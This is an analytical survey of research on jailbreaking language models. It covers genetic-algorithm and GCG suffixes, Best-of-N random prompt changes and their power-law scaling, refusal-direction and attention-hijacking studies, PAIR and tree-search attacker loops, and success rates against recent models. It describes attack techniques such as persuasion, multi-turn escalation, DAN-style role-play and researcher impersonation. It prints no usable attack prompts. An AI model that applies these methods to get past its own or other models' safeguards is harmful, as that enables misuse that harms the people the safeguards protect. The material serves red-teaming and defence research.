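A suffix can be readable and still be effective. *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026) searched for suffixes with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most successful candidates and needs no gradients. On Llama 3.2 3B, harmful requests succeeded 6.0% of the time without a suffix, 12.0% with a meaningless one and 19.6% with a readable one. Qwen 2.5 3B complied with 92.9% of the requests without a suffix, and both kinds of suffix slightly lowered that rate. The study therefore found an advantage for readable suffixes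 on only one small model, and its suffixes lost much of their effect when used on another model.

Readable suffixes make token-level optimisation harder to distinguish from framing. A program might find a sentence that a lay user could have written, and a reader couldn't tell from the sentence alone which had produced it.

### Best-of-N: random changes and many tries

An attacker without access to gradients can have a second language model rewrite the request after each refusal, or can make random changes. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) tested the random approach. A program makes many slightly garbled copies of a request, for example by changing capital letters, scrambling words or altering characters, and sends them until it gets a harmful answer or reaches a limit of N attempts. The request has to remain intelligible. The program needs only the model's replies, and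 failed attempts don't affect later ones.

With up to 10,000 tries for each of 159 HarmBench requests, the method succeeded on 89% of them with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single attempt with the plain request succeeded on 0.6% with Claude and none with Gemini. People checked the answers that the automatic judge had flagged, and counted an answer as a success even if it contained only part of the information. With a limit of 100 tries per request, a run on GPT-4o succeeded on about half the requests and cost $9.

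Repeating a request unchanged also works sometimes, so Hughes and colleagues compared this with randomly changing the request, using 500 tries for each approach. Random changes succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4o, 22 times the rate for unchanged requests. They succeeded on 68% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24% of requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro, both 3.5 times the rate for unchanged requests.

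The particular changes seem to matter less than the variety they create. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time, so a prompt found this way is less dependable than a good GCG suffix is on the model it was made for. The program is more useful to share than the prompts it finds, because it is simple to write and works with any model that accepts enough requests. With up to 7,200 tries, the method also succeeded on 56% of requests shown to GPT-4o as pictures of text and 71% of those spoken to a voice version of the model.

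Best-of-N can also make other jailbreaks more efficient. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it took about 6,000 tries to reach a 74% success rate by itself, but 274 when combined with many-shot prompting.

These results are from models released in 2024. They also don't reflect the chance that a provider monitoring accounts would notice thousands of garbled versions of one harmful request.

### Why more tries follow a power law

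Hughes and colleagues found a regular relationship between the attack success rate (ASR) and the number of tries:

−ln(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

If a is 3 and b is 0.3, the success rate is 5% after one try, 47% after 100 and 83% after 10,000. A developer can estimate a and b from a short test, then use the law to predict how likely a more persistent attacker is to succeed. For text, Hughes and colleagues used results from 1,000 tries to predict the success rate after 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

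The power law is puzzling because the failure rate for any one request should fall much faster. If each try succeeds with probability p, all N tries fail with probability (1 − p)^N. At p = 10%, this is about 1% after 44 tries and 0.01% after 88. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that individual requests behave this way in the Best-of-N data.

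They showed that the power law comes from averaging over requests of different difficulty. If p, the chance that a single try succeeds, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests, the average share of failures after N tries is the integral of (1 − p)^N from 0 to 1, which equals 1/(N + 1). This share is 10% after nine tries and 1% after 99, so each tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many tries. Progress slows because easy requests succeed early and the remaining ones have small values of p.

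The exponent b depends on how many requests are nearly impossible. If the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), the average follows a power law with exponent b. When requests are spread evenly, the density is constant, so b = 1.

This explains why Llama 3 8B's average failure rate fell faster than a power law in the Best-of-N study. Every request succeeded within the permitted number of tries, so there was no group of nearly impossible requests to slow the decline.

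*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models Under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that most safety tests underestimate the danger because they allow only one or a few attempts, whereas an attacker can automate thousands. Its method estimates how p varies between requests to predict the results of a longer attack. The method assumes that p follows a beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and this assumption leads to an exact power law.

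### Where the power law breaks down

Two papers from 2026 disagree about what happens when the law fails. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, combined repeated sampling with adversarial suffixes. On weaker models such as Llama 3.2 3B, the failure rate after k tries fell roughly in proportion to

e^(−μk) × k^(−ν)

The first factor is an exponential, which dominates after enough tries if μ is greater than zero. The second is a power law with exponent ν. Halder and colleagues explain the change by looking at the requests most likely to get a safe answer. Without a suffix, some requests get a safe answer almost every time, which slows the rise in the average success rate. With a strong suffix, even the hardest request may have a real chance of success on each try. On Llama 3.2 3B, the highest probability of a safe answer for any request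 fell from nearly 100% to about 90%. At 90%, the chance of 50 safe answers in a row is about 0.5%.

The power law still held in attacks on a stronger OpenAI model. The paper calls this model GPT-Turbo-4.5 in one place but lists only GPT-Turbo-3.5 and GPT-4 in another, so it is unclear which model was attacked.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that no fixed power law held in the first place. In tests on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the exponent kept changing as the number of tries grew, from about 0.1 at the start to above 2 after hundreds. A fixed-exponent law fitted to the first 100 tries predicted the results at 10,000 poorly. Biroli's own model predicted them better by assuming a lognormal distribution of difficulty, which has fewer nearly impossible requests than a power law requires.

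Biroli attributes the exponential stage to the limited number of test requests. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once the others have almost certainly succeeded, the average depends on that request alone and falls exponentially, as it would for any single request. When Biroli took random subsets of the 400 requests, the exponential stage began sooner in the smaller subsets. This matches Schaeffer and colleagues' earlier account of Llama 3 8B, where the set contained no request hard enough to sustain the power law.

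Biroli's experiments don't disprove Halder and colleagues' explanation, because they had no adversarial suffixes. A suffix could still give every request a minimum chance of success. Repeating Halder and colleagues' experiment with larger sets of requests would help to decide between the two explanations. The exponential stage should start later as the set grows if it is due to the set's size, but at about the same point if it is due to the suffix.

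On either account, a developer who fits a fixed power law to a short test may underestimate a persistent attacker. Hughes and colleagues had already seen signs of this in their forecasts, which were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

The number of tries an attacker needs is harder to establish than the shape of the curve. When a lenient automatic judge scored one Qwen model's answers, the exponential stage began at about 100 tries. With a stricter judge, it hadn't begun after 10,000, and Biroli estimates that it would begin at about 20,000. People who checked a sample of the answers agreed with only 14% of the lenient judge's "harmful" labels and 79% of the stricter judge's. Most of the experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of changing its letters, although a smaller test with altered letters showed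 the same pattern.

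## What the attacks change inside the model

Role-play, Base64, a hundred invented dialogues and a machine-made suffix look very different, but they could all have the same effect inside the model. One hypothesis is that every successful jailbreak weakens a single internal signal that produces refusals. Another is that some jailbreaks stop the model from recognising harm, while others let it recognise the harm but keep that from triggering a refusal. In the detective-novel example, a jailbroken model may not recognise that the user wants the ending, or it may recognise this and answer anyway.

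If every jailbreak weakens the same signal inside the model, developers could stop attacks that nobody has invented yet by monitoring or strengthening that signal.

### The refusal direction

As a model processes a token, each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, that represents the token in its context. Just as two numbers give a point on a sheet of paper, several thousand give a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Many researchers think concepts correspond to directions in this space, and that a concept is more strongly present the further the point lies along its direction.

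In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction for refusal in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. They did this at every layer and each template token (a marker that the software adds between the user's message and the model's answer), which produced a set of candidate directions. They kept the one that best controlled refusal on other instructions.

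To remove this direction, they subtracted the part of each activation x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

Here r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. If r is (1, 0) and x is (5, 2), then x′ is (0, 2), so the component along r is removed and the rest is unchanged.

The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests, but largely stopped refusing when the researchers removed the direction. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked about the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous.

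In these experiments, the researchers intervened on the signal and observed a change in behaviour. A probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations, gives weaker evidence of causation. It may distinguish refused requests from answered ones using information that has no influence on the answer.

Removing the direction did little other damage. In the largest model from each family, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which covers subjects such as misinformation and stereotypes, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

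However, the direction may not account for all refusals. A permanent version of the edit gave a 79.9% attack success rate on Llama 2 7B without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with the default one, which contains safety guidelines. Qwen 7B, whose default system prompt is minimal, had similar rates with and without it. Arditi and colleagues doubt that the prompts' content fully explains the difference between the models. Llama may also have been able to refuse in a way that did not depend on r.

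### Several kinds of refusal

Later research found that refusal has a more complicated structure. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in different languages, Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability. The directions differed, but those for safety and content rules were more similar to each other than to the rest.

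Steering a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. But removing directions showed that refusal had several components. A single direction may therefore be a reasonable approximation for the refusals that jailbreaks target, but not a complete description.

The original refusal direction is also not enough to tell which of the two hypotheses is right, because it may combine recognising harm with refusing. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, so the difference between their average activations on the two sets could reflect either harm or refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger".

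*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) measured harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and refusal at a template token after it. Most of the jailbreaks it examined generally suppressed the refusal signal, but in some cases the activations still represented the request as harmful. Persuasion sometimes changed the harmfulness signal too, so that the activations represented a harmful request as harmless.

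This is some of the best evidence that jailbreaks work in more than one way. It also makes it harder to classify persuasion as a case of competing objectives, because a good argument for revealing the ending of a novel may make the question seem acceptable, so the objectives no longer conflict. However, these signals were only measured during an attack, and they don't prove that the model complied because it had stopped recognising the harm.

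Separating harmfulness from refusal could also explain an apparent conflict between earlier studies. Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix strongly suppressed the refusal direction, whereas *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) found that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results make sense if a suffix prevents refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

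*HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions differ most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. It proposes that some jailbreaks exploit this gap by suppressing refusal, whether or not the harm signal is present.

### Using one jailbreak's vector to block another

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) compared 25 types of jailbreak on four open chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The types included role-play, bans on refusal phrases, split words and GCG suffixes. For each type that worked well, they measured how adding the jailbreak to a request changed the activations in the model's middle layer. The average change is that type's jailbreak vector.

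The vectors pointed in broadly similar directions. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

Ball and colleagues then subtracted one of the vectors from the model's activations as it processed jailbreak prompts that had previously succeeded. A vector from one type of jailbreak usually blocked the other types too. The vector from split words and the one from GCG suffixes each stopped all 260 test prompts on both Vicuna models. Across all vectors and models, the average success rate fell from 100% to 14% or less, while subtracting a random vector of the same size lowered it to between 57% and 71%.

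Adding a jailbreak vector also made models answer plain harmful requests. On Vicuna 13B, the success rate was between 34% and 83%, depending on the vector, compared with 3% for a random vector.

Ball and colleagues conclude that the jailbreaks share a component. Subtracting the vector is an intervention, but it doesn't show that the jailbreaks all work in the same way. It may push the model so strongly towards refusing that it refuses no matter how the jailbreak worked.

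They also tested whether jailbreaks make a request seem less harmful to the model, by comparing its activations with a harmfulness direction. Most of the successful jailbreaks reduced the harmfulness signal at the end of the prompt, but a larger reduction did not mean a higher success rate. Hiding the request among harmless writing tasks, such as a sonnet and a limerick, caused one of the largest reductions but succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. On Qwen1.5 14B, a role-play with an evil confidant seemed to reduce the signal less but succeeded 97% of the time.

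Dilution may explain part of the reduction, since a prompt that hides one harmful request among several writing tasks is mostly harmless. The position of the measurement is also a problem, because Arditi and colleagues had found the refusal signal at the end of the prompt. When Ball and colleagues built the harmfulness direction from all the tokens in the instruction instead, the reductions were smaller on three of the four models. They describe this part of the study as correlational and suggest that hiding harm may not be the only way a jailbreak can work.

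### How a suffix captures attention

Research on suffixes describes in more detail how a refusal fails. Components called attention heads pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head assigns the earlier tokens weights that add up to 1, so more weight on one part of the prompt leaves less for the others.

Arditi and colleagues tested one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B with 128 harmful instructions. The suffix reduced the refusal signal to about the level of a harmless request, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the signal normally attended to the harmful instruction, but with the adversarial suffix they attended to the suffix instead.

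Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied this effect on a much larger scale in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each optimised on a single request, and combined them with 741 harmful instructions. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

To find out which part of the process mattered, researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to one part of the text at a time. Almost every attack failed when they blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens, while blocking the suffix's other connections only occasionally made an attack fail.

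GCG searches for suffixes that make the model begin with a compliant opening such as "Sure", but the suffixes it finds evidently do more than that. Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the test with an affirmative opening already in place, and for most suffixes, blocking the connection to the template tokens still stopped more than 60% of attacks.

A second intervention paired failed attacks with successful ones on the same request and copied the attention heads' outputs at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. The failed attack then succeeded in most cases. The connection from the suffix to the template tokens is therefore necessary for these attacks and often enough to make them work.

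Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how strongly a suffix dominates the last template token using this score:

D = (s · y) / (y · y)

Here y is the total output of the attention heads at that token, and s is the part that comes from the suffix. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the rest of the prompt contributes (1, −1), so y is (4, 0). The suffix then scores 12/16, or 0.75, and the rest of the prompt scores 0.25.

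Successful GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high on attention capture as other kinds of added text, including a handwritten jailbreak that demanded agreement and cooperation. A handwritten instruction can therefore work without capturing as much attention, which suggests that it may suppress refusal through a partly different mechanism.

Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to dominate more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in one layer. The correlation alone doesn't show that dominance makes a suffix work on more requests, but two further experiments support the idea. When the search rewarded suffixes for capturing attention, their average success rate across requests rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma 2, from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5 1.5B.

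The other experiment reduced the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to the template tokens to a tenth of their normal size. A set of attacks that had succeeded about 60% of the time then succeeded 9% of the time on Gemma, 16% on Qwen and 24% on Llama. Performance on ordinary tasks fell by at most about two percentage points. Ben-Tov and colleagues did not test suffixes designed to overcome this defence, and they leave open whether the mechanism extends to other kinds of attack.

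### Comparing attacks by their hidden states

*SoK*, the survey of attacks and defences from the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, makes a broader but less conclusive comparison. For each attack, it compared the average hidden states of successful and failed prompts at each layer. The difference was usually greatest in the final layers. Best-of-N and a cipher attack produced a sharp change near the output, whereas translating the request into other languages produced a gradual change from the middle layers onwards.

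*SoK* interprets the late changes as a disruption of the model's decision-making. But the final layers determine the next token, so they would differ between a model about to comply and one about to refuse, whatever the cause.

The survey also plotted successful prompts from different attacks in two dimensions. At layer 5, each attack formed its own cluster. At layer 30, harmless prompts formed a tight group, and all the jailbreaks lay in a separate region. The attacks may converge on one mechanism, but the pattern has other possible explanations. A cipher, a computer program and a story look different, so their early activations should differ too. At layer 30, the jailbreaks could be separate from the harmless prompts because of their unusual format or harmful subject. The plotting method, t-SNE, mainly preserves which points are close neighbours, so the size of the gap between groups means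 little.

A better test would add plain harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless requests in the same unusual formats. Successful jailbreaks that resembled the harmless requests in late layers might be hiding the harm from the model, while the model might still be recognising the harm in those that stayed close to the refused requests. Researchers would then need to alter the activations to find out whether these similarities affected the answer.

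The survey also tested Hidden State Guard, a defence that uses the model's activations to detect jailbreaks before the model answers. On Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, it reduced the success rates of 11 of the 13 attacks by at least 96%. These included persuasion, a cipher, Best-of-N and requests disguised as computer code. It did much worse against translated requests, whose success rates fell by 20% on Mistral and 49% on Llama, and against ActorBreaker, which spreads an attack over several turns.

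One detector can therefore find traces of many different attacks, though some attacks leave much weaker traces. These traces may not cause the model to comply, since a detector can be useful even if it only recognises strange prompts. *SoK* notes that defences of this type still need testing against attackers who adapt to them.

### Many-shot prompts, encodings and larger models

In the evidence so far, several kinds of jailbreak weaken a refusal signal, though seemingly by different routes, and persuasion can sometimes also weaken the model's recognition of harm. It is less clear where many-shot prompting and full encodings fit. Ball and colleagues left out Base64 and ROT13, and suggested that many-shot prompting might work through a different process. The closest they came to testing it was a prompt with a few examples of inappropriate requests and answers.

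Researchers could measure the harmfulness and refusal signals after 4, 16, 64 and 256 shots. If the refusal signal weakened steadily while the harmfulness signal stayed high, the examples would probably be overriding refusal without hiding the harm from the model. Artificially restoring the refusal signal would then test whether its decline had caused the model to comply.

When a request is encoded, a measurement at the end of the prompt could come too early, because the model may decode the request only while reasoning or answering. *HARC* measures both signals in the answer as well as the prompt, which could help to distinguish late recognition from no recognition.

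Most of these studies use small open models, because outsiders can't inspect or change the activations of closed ones. Arditi and colleagues included models with up to 72 billion parameters, but analysed suffixes only in the smallest. Recent work still relies on small open models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, computed refusal directions for Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. It measured them at different token positions in the two models, so even at this size researchers can't assume that one measurement will suit every model.

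## Which techniques still succeed against current models

Most of the success rates above come from tests on models that developers have since replaced. Ready-made templates, whether role-plays or ciphers, usually fail on the leading closed models of 2026. Prompts written for a specific request still work sometimes, particularly if the attacker can revise them after a refusal.

An attacker prepares a static attack in advance but changes an adaptive one in response to the target's replies. Anyone can adapt a prompt by hand in a chat window, and researchers automate this with a second language model.

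### How an attacker model rewrites a prompt

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) uses an attacker model, a target and a scorer. In the detective-novel example, the attacker model sends a prompt requesting the murderer's name, and the target returns a refusal. The scorer rates how close the reply is to an answer. The attacker model then uses the refusal to generate a new prompt, perhaps one claiming that a book club has finished the novel and wants to check its notes. This repeats until the scorer rates a reply as a success or the rounds run out.

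Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) tests several rewrites of a prompt at once. The attacker model writes a few variations, and the scorer rates the target's replies. The program keeps only the most promising variations and has the attacker model write new ones based on them, so it can drop an excuse early if it isn't working.

Like Best-of-N, both methods need only the target's replies, but they also use refusals to improve later prompts. The attacker model must write manipulative prompts without refusing, so researchers often use an open model with its refusal behaviour removed.

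### Templates, persuasion and search on three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested both methods on Anthropic's Claude models. The test set had 7,826 harmful requests in 55 subcategories, from malware to copyright infringement.

Franco compared the two methods with persuasion and with six static templates. For persuasion, the attacker model rewrote each request once, without seeing any reply. The templates were Base64, character ciphers, split words, a few example dialogues, a DAN-style role-play, and a request for a Wikipedia article. An answer counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

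| Technique | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The PAIR figures cover only about half of the requests, so they can't settle whether PAIR or TAP works better.

The table exaggerates the gap between templates and search because an "attempt" is a single prompt for the templates but a whole search for tree search, which could involve up to 36 prompts with Franco's settings. A fairer comparison treats the six templates as one attack with six tries. Even if every success involved a different request, the templates would have succeeded on 80 requests with Opus 4.8 and 17 with Fable 5. Tree search succeeded on 667 and 393, about 8 and 23 times as many.

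Franco pooled the results for all six templates, so there is no separate rate for encodings. Each template had 7,826 tries per model, so even if Base64 produced every success, its rate was at most 1.0% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. The same limits apply to the DAN-style role-play. Base64 did much better on GPT-4 and GPT-4o in earlier studies, and differences in requests and judges are unlikely to explain the whole decline.

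Persuasion did much better than the templates, although it also used one prompt and no feedback. Unlike the templates, its prompt was written for the particular request. Tailoring prompts in this way may also explain much of tree search's success. Just over half of the successful searches against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 succeeded at the first step, when the attacker model had received few refusals or none. (The totals behind this figure, 477 and 670, differ slightly from the confirmed successes in the main results.) Adapting to refusals added more successes, but the gains fell sharply by the third step.

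Franco's study examined a set of confirmed answers by hand, all from persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1. About a fifth of them began like a refusal or a lesson and then supplied the forbidden content. One declined to help with manipulation and then listed the tactics as things "to recognise". A judge that searched for refusal phrases would have missed such answers.

The study doesn't report how often the models answered the same requests without an attack. A model may well answer plain questions in some subcategories, such as medical and financial advice, so part of the success may not be due to the attack.

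### Why Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor

Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three models, but persuasion succeeded on it 18 times as often as on Fable 5. Franco changed the attacker model between the two tests, from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters to a Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion. The newer attacker may have written better prompts.

Franco doubts that this explains everything, because a stronger attacker should have improved both techniques by similar amounts. Tree search improved only 1.7-fold, and its success rate fell in one category, child safety, from 10.2% to 5.5%. Neither argument is conclusive. An attacker that writes a better first prompt would help a one-shot attack more than a search with many chances, and Anthropic may have improved the model's training on child safety in particular. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco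 has not done so.

The tree search against Fable 5.1 also used a different scorer, the attacker model itself. The judges confirmed 93.8% of the successes it reported, compared with 59.9% of those reported for Fable 5. The new scorer seems to have been stricter, and it may have missed more real successes, since the judges never saw the replies it rejected.

Part of Fable 5's advantage came from empty replies, which it gave to 43.9% of the persuasion and tree-search attempts, compared with 23.6% for Fable 5.1 and 9.0% for Opus 4.8. When Franco counted only attempts that got an answer, tree search had similar success rates on all three models (9.7% on Fable 5, 10.1% on Opus 4.8 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1). The rates for persuasion still differed widely, at 0.7%, 3.1% and 9.5% respectively.

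Franco concludes that the models differ mainly in how well they resist persuasion. The calculation has a weakness because each model answered a different set of prompts, and Fable 5 may not have answered the ones that would have succeeded. From a user's point of view, though, an empty reply also stops the attack, whatever caused it.

The models were vulnerable on different subjects. With persuasion and tree search combined, requests about phishing and ransomware succeeded 26.7% of the time on Opus 4.8 but almost never on either Fable model. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, and Fable 5 on misinformation, at 21.7%. A technique can therefore work well on one subject even if its average success rate across all subjects is low.

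The ranking depends partly on the judges. Fable 5 did best under every rule, but if one judge's vote had been enough, Opus 4.8 would have done slightly worse than Fable 5.1. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed only 20.0% of the reported successes, while GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5%.

### Suffixes and long prompts

Franco tested neither adversarial suffixes nor long many-shot prompts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives newer figures for suffixes. The suffix attack GCG succeeded on 98.3% of requests with GPT-3.5, 12.7% with GPT-4o and 1.3% with Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025. Allowing more queries raised the rate on Claude only to 2%.

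Another attack in the same group, called "Adaptive" in the paper, rose from 11.9% to 44% on Claude Sonnet 4 when it was allowed more queries. It reached only 9% on GPT-4o, less than GCG did. These results fit earlier evidence that suffixes have largely stopped transferring to well-protected models, but Claude Sonnet 4 is more than a year old.

The most recent figures for many-shot prompting are still those from Chen and colleagues, which cover models from 2024 and 2025. Results for Franco's template are weak evidence about many-shot prompting because it contains only a few example dialogues, and Claude 2.0 also resisted short prompts of this kind but not long ones.

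### Attacks that unfold over a conversation

Adaptive attacks were also more successful in other tests, though with exceptions. In May 2026, Cisco, which sells security products, compared single prompts with attacks that developed over several turns on 15 closed models from five companies. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), success rates on Anthropic's models rose from a few per cent with single prompts to between 11% and 16% over several turns. They rose from a few per cent to nearly 25% on GPT-5.4, and from about 18% to 73% on Gemini 3 Pro.

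The attackers used role-play, ambiguous context, new reasons after a refusal, requests broken into harmless-looking parts, and gradual escalation. A person could do all of this by typing. Part of the increase may come from the extra chances a longer conversation allows.

The highest rate was 88%, on Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning. Turning reasoning on cut it roughly in half. Reasoning had helped a small Qwen model resist garbled spelling, and here it seems to have also helped against attacks in readable language. Unlike most models, Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better in long conversations than in single prompts. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate, about 8%. Cisco suggests that developers publish success rates for each family of strategies whenever they release a model.

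*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (January 2026) similarly found that models often resisted static templates but were highly susceptible to automated attacks that broke a harmful aim into steps over several turns. On its worst-case measure, GPT-5.2 was rated 82% safe and Grok 4.1 Fast 4%, so the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of technique.

Evidence from the last months of 2026 is thinner. *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and also used its latest automated attackers. The figures are the company's own, cover only cyberattacks, and describe the model more than the product around it. GPT-5.6 Sol also has safeguard classifiers, and FAR.AI's random and expert-guided combinations of published techniques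 produced no universal jailbreak for it, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched a public tracker in December. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index, also launched in December, that scores models on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and includes a test of common jailbreak techniques. Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated techniques, but for now a high score is better evidence of resistance to familiar attacks than to a persistent attacker.

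In November, Anthropic also argued that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

### Where static attacks still work

Static attacks still work on models whose developers have not dealt with them. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, and published the results in *Security Stress Test* (2026). Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including cyberattacks and chemical weapons. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model also worked on V4-Pro without changes.

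A simple claim about who the user is can also still affect whether a model gives a usable answer. Tech against Terrorism, an organisation in London, tested 134 models with 627 requests that a terrorist might make. According to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026), 16.9% of requests got a usable answer when the user claimed to be a safety researcher, compared with just under 2% when the user claimed to be a terrorist planning an attack.

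The claim to be a researcher is static, short and available to anyone. But comparing it with a stated terrorist plan overstates how much it helps, because announcing the plan gives the model an extra reason to refuse. A request with no stated purpose would be a better baseline. The average also covers 134 models of very different quality, so it is a poor guide to the best-protected ones.

The success of a static attack can depend on text unrelated to safety. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, prepared jailbreak prompts for seven open models, then sent them again with only the system prompt changed. The new system prompts gave the model a personality, for example an especially conscientious one. One attack's success rate rose from 2% to 58% on Llama 2 7B, while another's fell from 54% to as little as 2% on Llama 3.1 8B.

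In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful. No personality was consistently safer or more dangerous. Plain harmful requests failed every time, so the personalities alone did not remove the models' refusals. The models are small and mostly old, but the result is a reason to be cautious about any single success rate, since companies usually add their own system prompts.

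### Students against a small Italian model

People with limited time choose different techniques from those an automated test uses. Giarrusso and colleagues gave 48 students on a Master's course in AI and robotics at Sapienza University of Rome two-hour sessions to attack Minerva 7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The students produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded.

| Technique | Conversations | Success rate |
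|---|---|---|
| Ready-made optimised strings | 51 | 23.5% |
| Misleading examples, false premises or gradual escalation | 198 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 14.4% |
| Distraction and overload | 289 | 13.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 11.9% |
| Claims of special access | 100 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 6.4% |

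Many conversations used several techniques, so they count in more than one row. Impersonation and fiction appeared in 51.0% of them. Giarrusso and colleagues don't explain this preference, but such prompts take no preparation and suit almost any task. Famous examples may also have influenced the students, since 240 of the 331 uses of role-play in combined attacks asked the model to act as another AI, as DAN does. Presenting a request as research or some other harmless activity, which the study places in the same family, was the only technique that succeeded at least once on all nine tasks.

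Encoding had the lowest success rate of the seven families in their scheme, probably in part because a model with 7 billion parameters can't read many codes, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read most Base64. By contrast, the much more capable models in Franco's study could probably read the codes but refused anyway.

The low rate may also be due to chance. With 13 successes in 139 conversations, the plausible range is roughly 5% to 15%, which includes the overall rate of 13.6%. The rate also depends on how attacks are classified. The scheme lists machine-found trigger strings under encoding and obfuscation, but the results separate out attacks that relied on them. Adding the 51 conversations with ready-made strings would raise the family's rate to 13.2%, close to the overall rate.

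Those strings had the highest success rate in the study, although the students had only copied them. Copying such a string can therefore still work on a weakly protected model. But three of the nine tasks, such as getting the model to reveal a secret word, tested rules in the system prompt, and success on them is closer to prompt injection than to a jailbreak.

### Why the static–adaptive distinction predicts more

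The difference between expert and lay techniques does not explain two results. In Franco's tests, DAN, a lay technique, and ciphers, an expert one, belonged to the same set of templates, and both failed. On Fable 5.1, persuasion, which needs no technical knowledge, came within about a percentage point of tree search.

Fixed templates fail because, once they are public, developers can add them to safety training or, as OpenAI does, rerun them on each new model. This works equally well against a hobbyist's role-play and a researcher's suffix. A developer who skips it leaves its models open to both, as the old jailbreak for DeepSeek showed. An attack written anew for each request has no fixed wording to train on, so the model has to recognise its purpose from wording it hasn't seen.

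One-shot persuasion doesn't fit this distinction neatly. It isn't adaptive, because the attacker model never sees a reply, but each prompt is new. Part of the advantage of adaptive attacks seems to come from using new prompts, and the rest from feedback. A test could separate the two effects by having one attacker model write 36 unrelated versions of a request and another write 36 versions informed by refusals.

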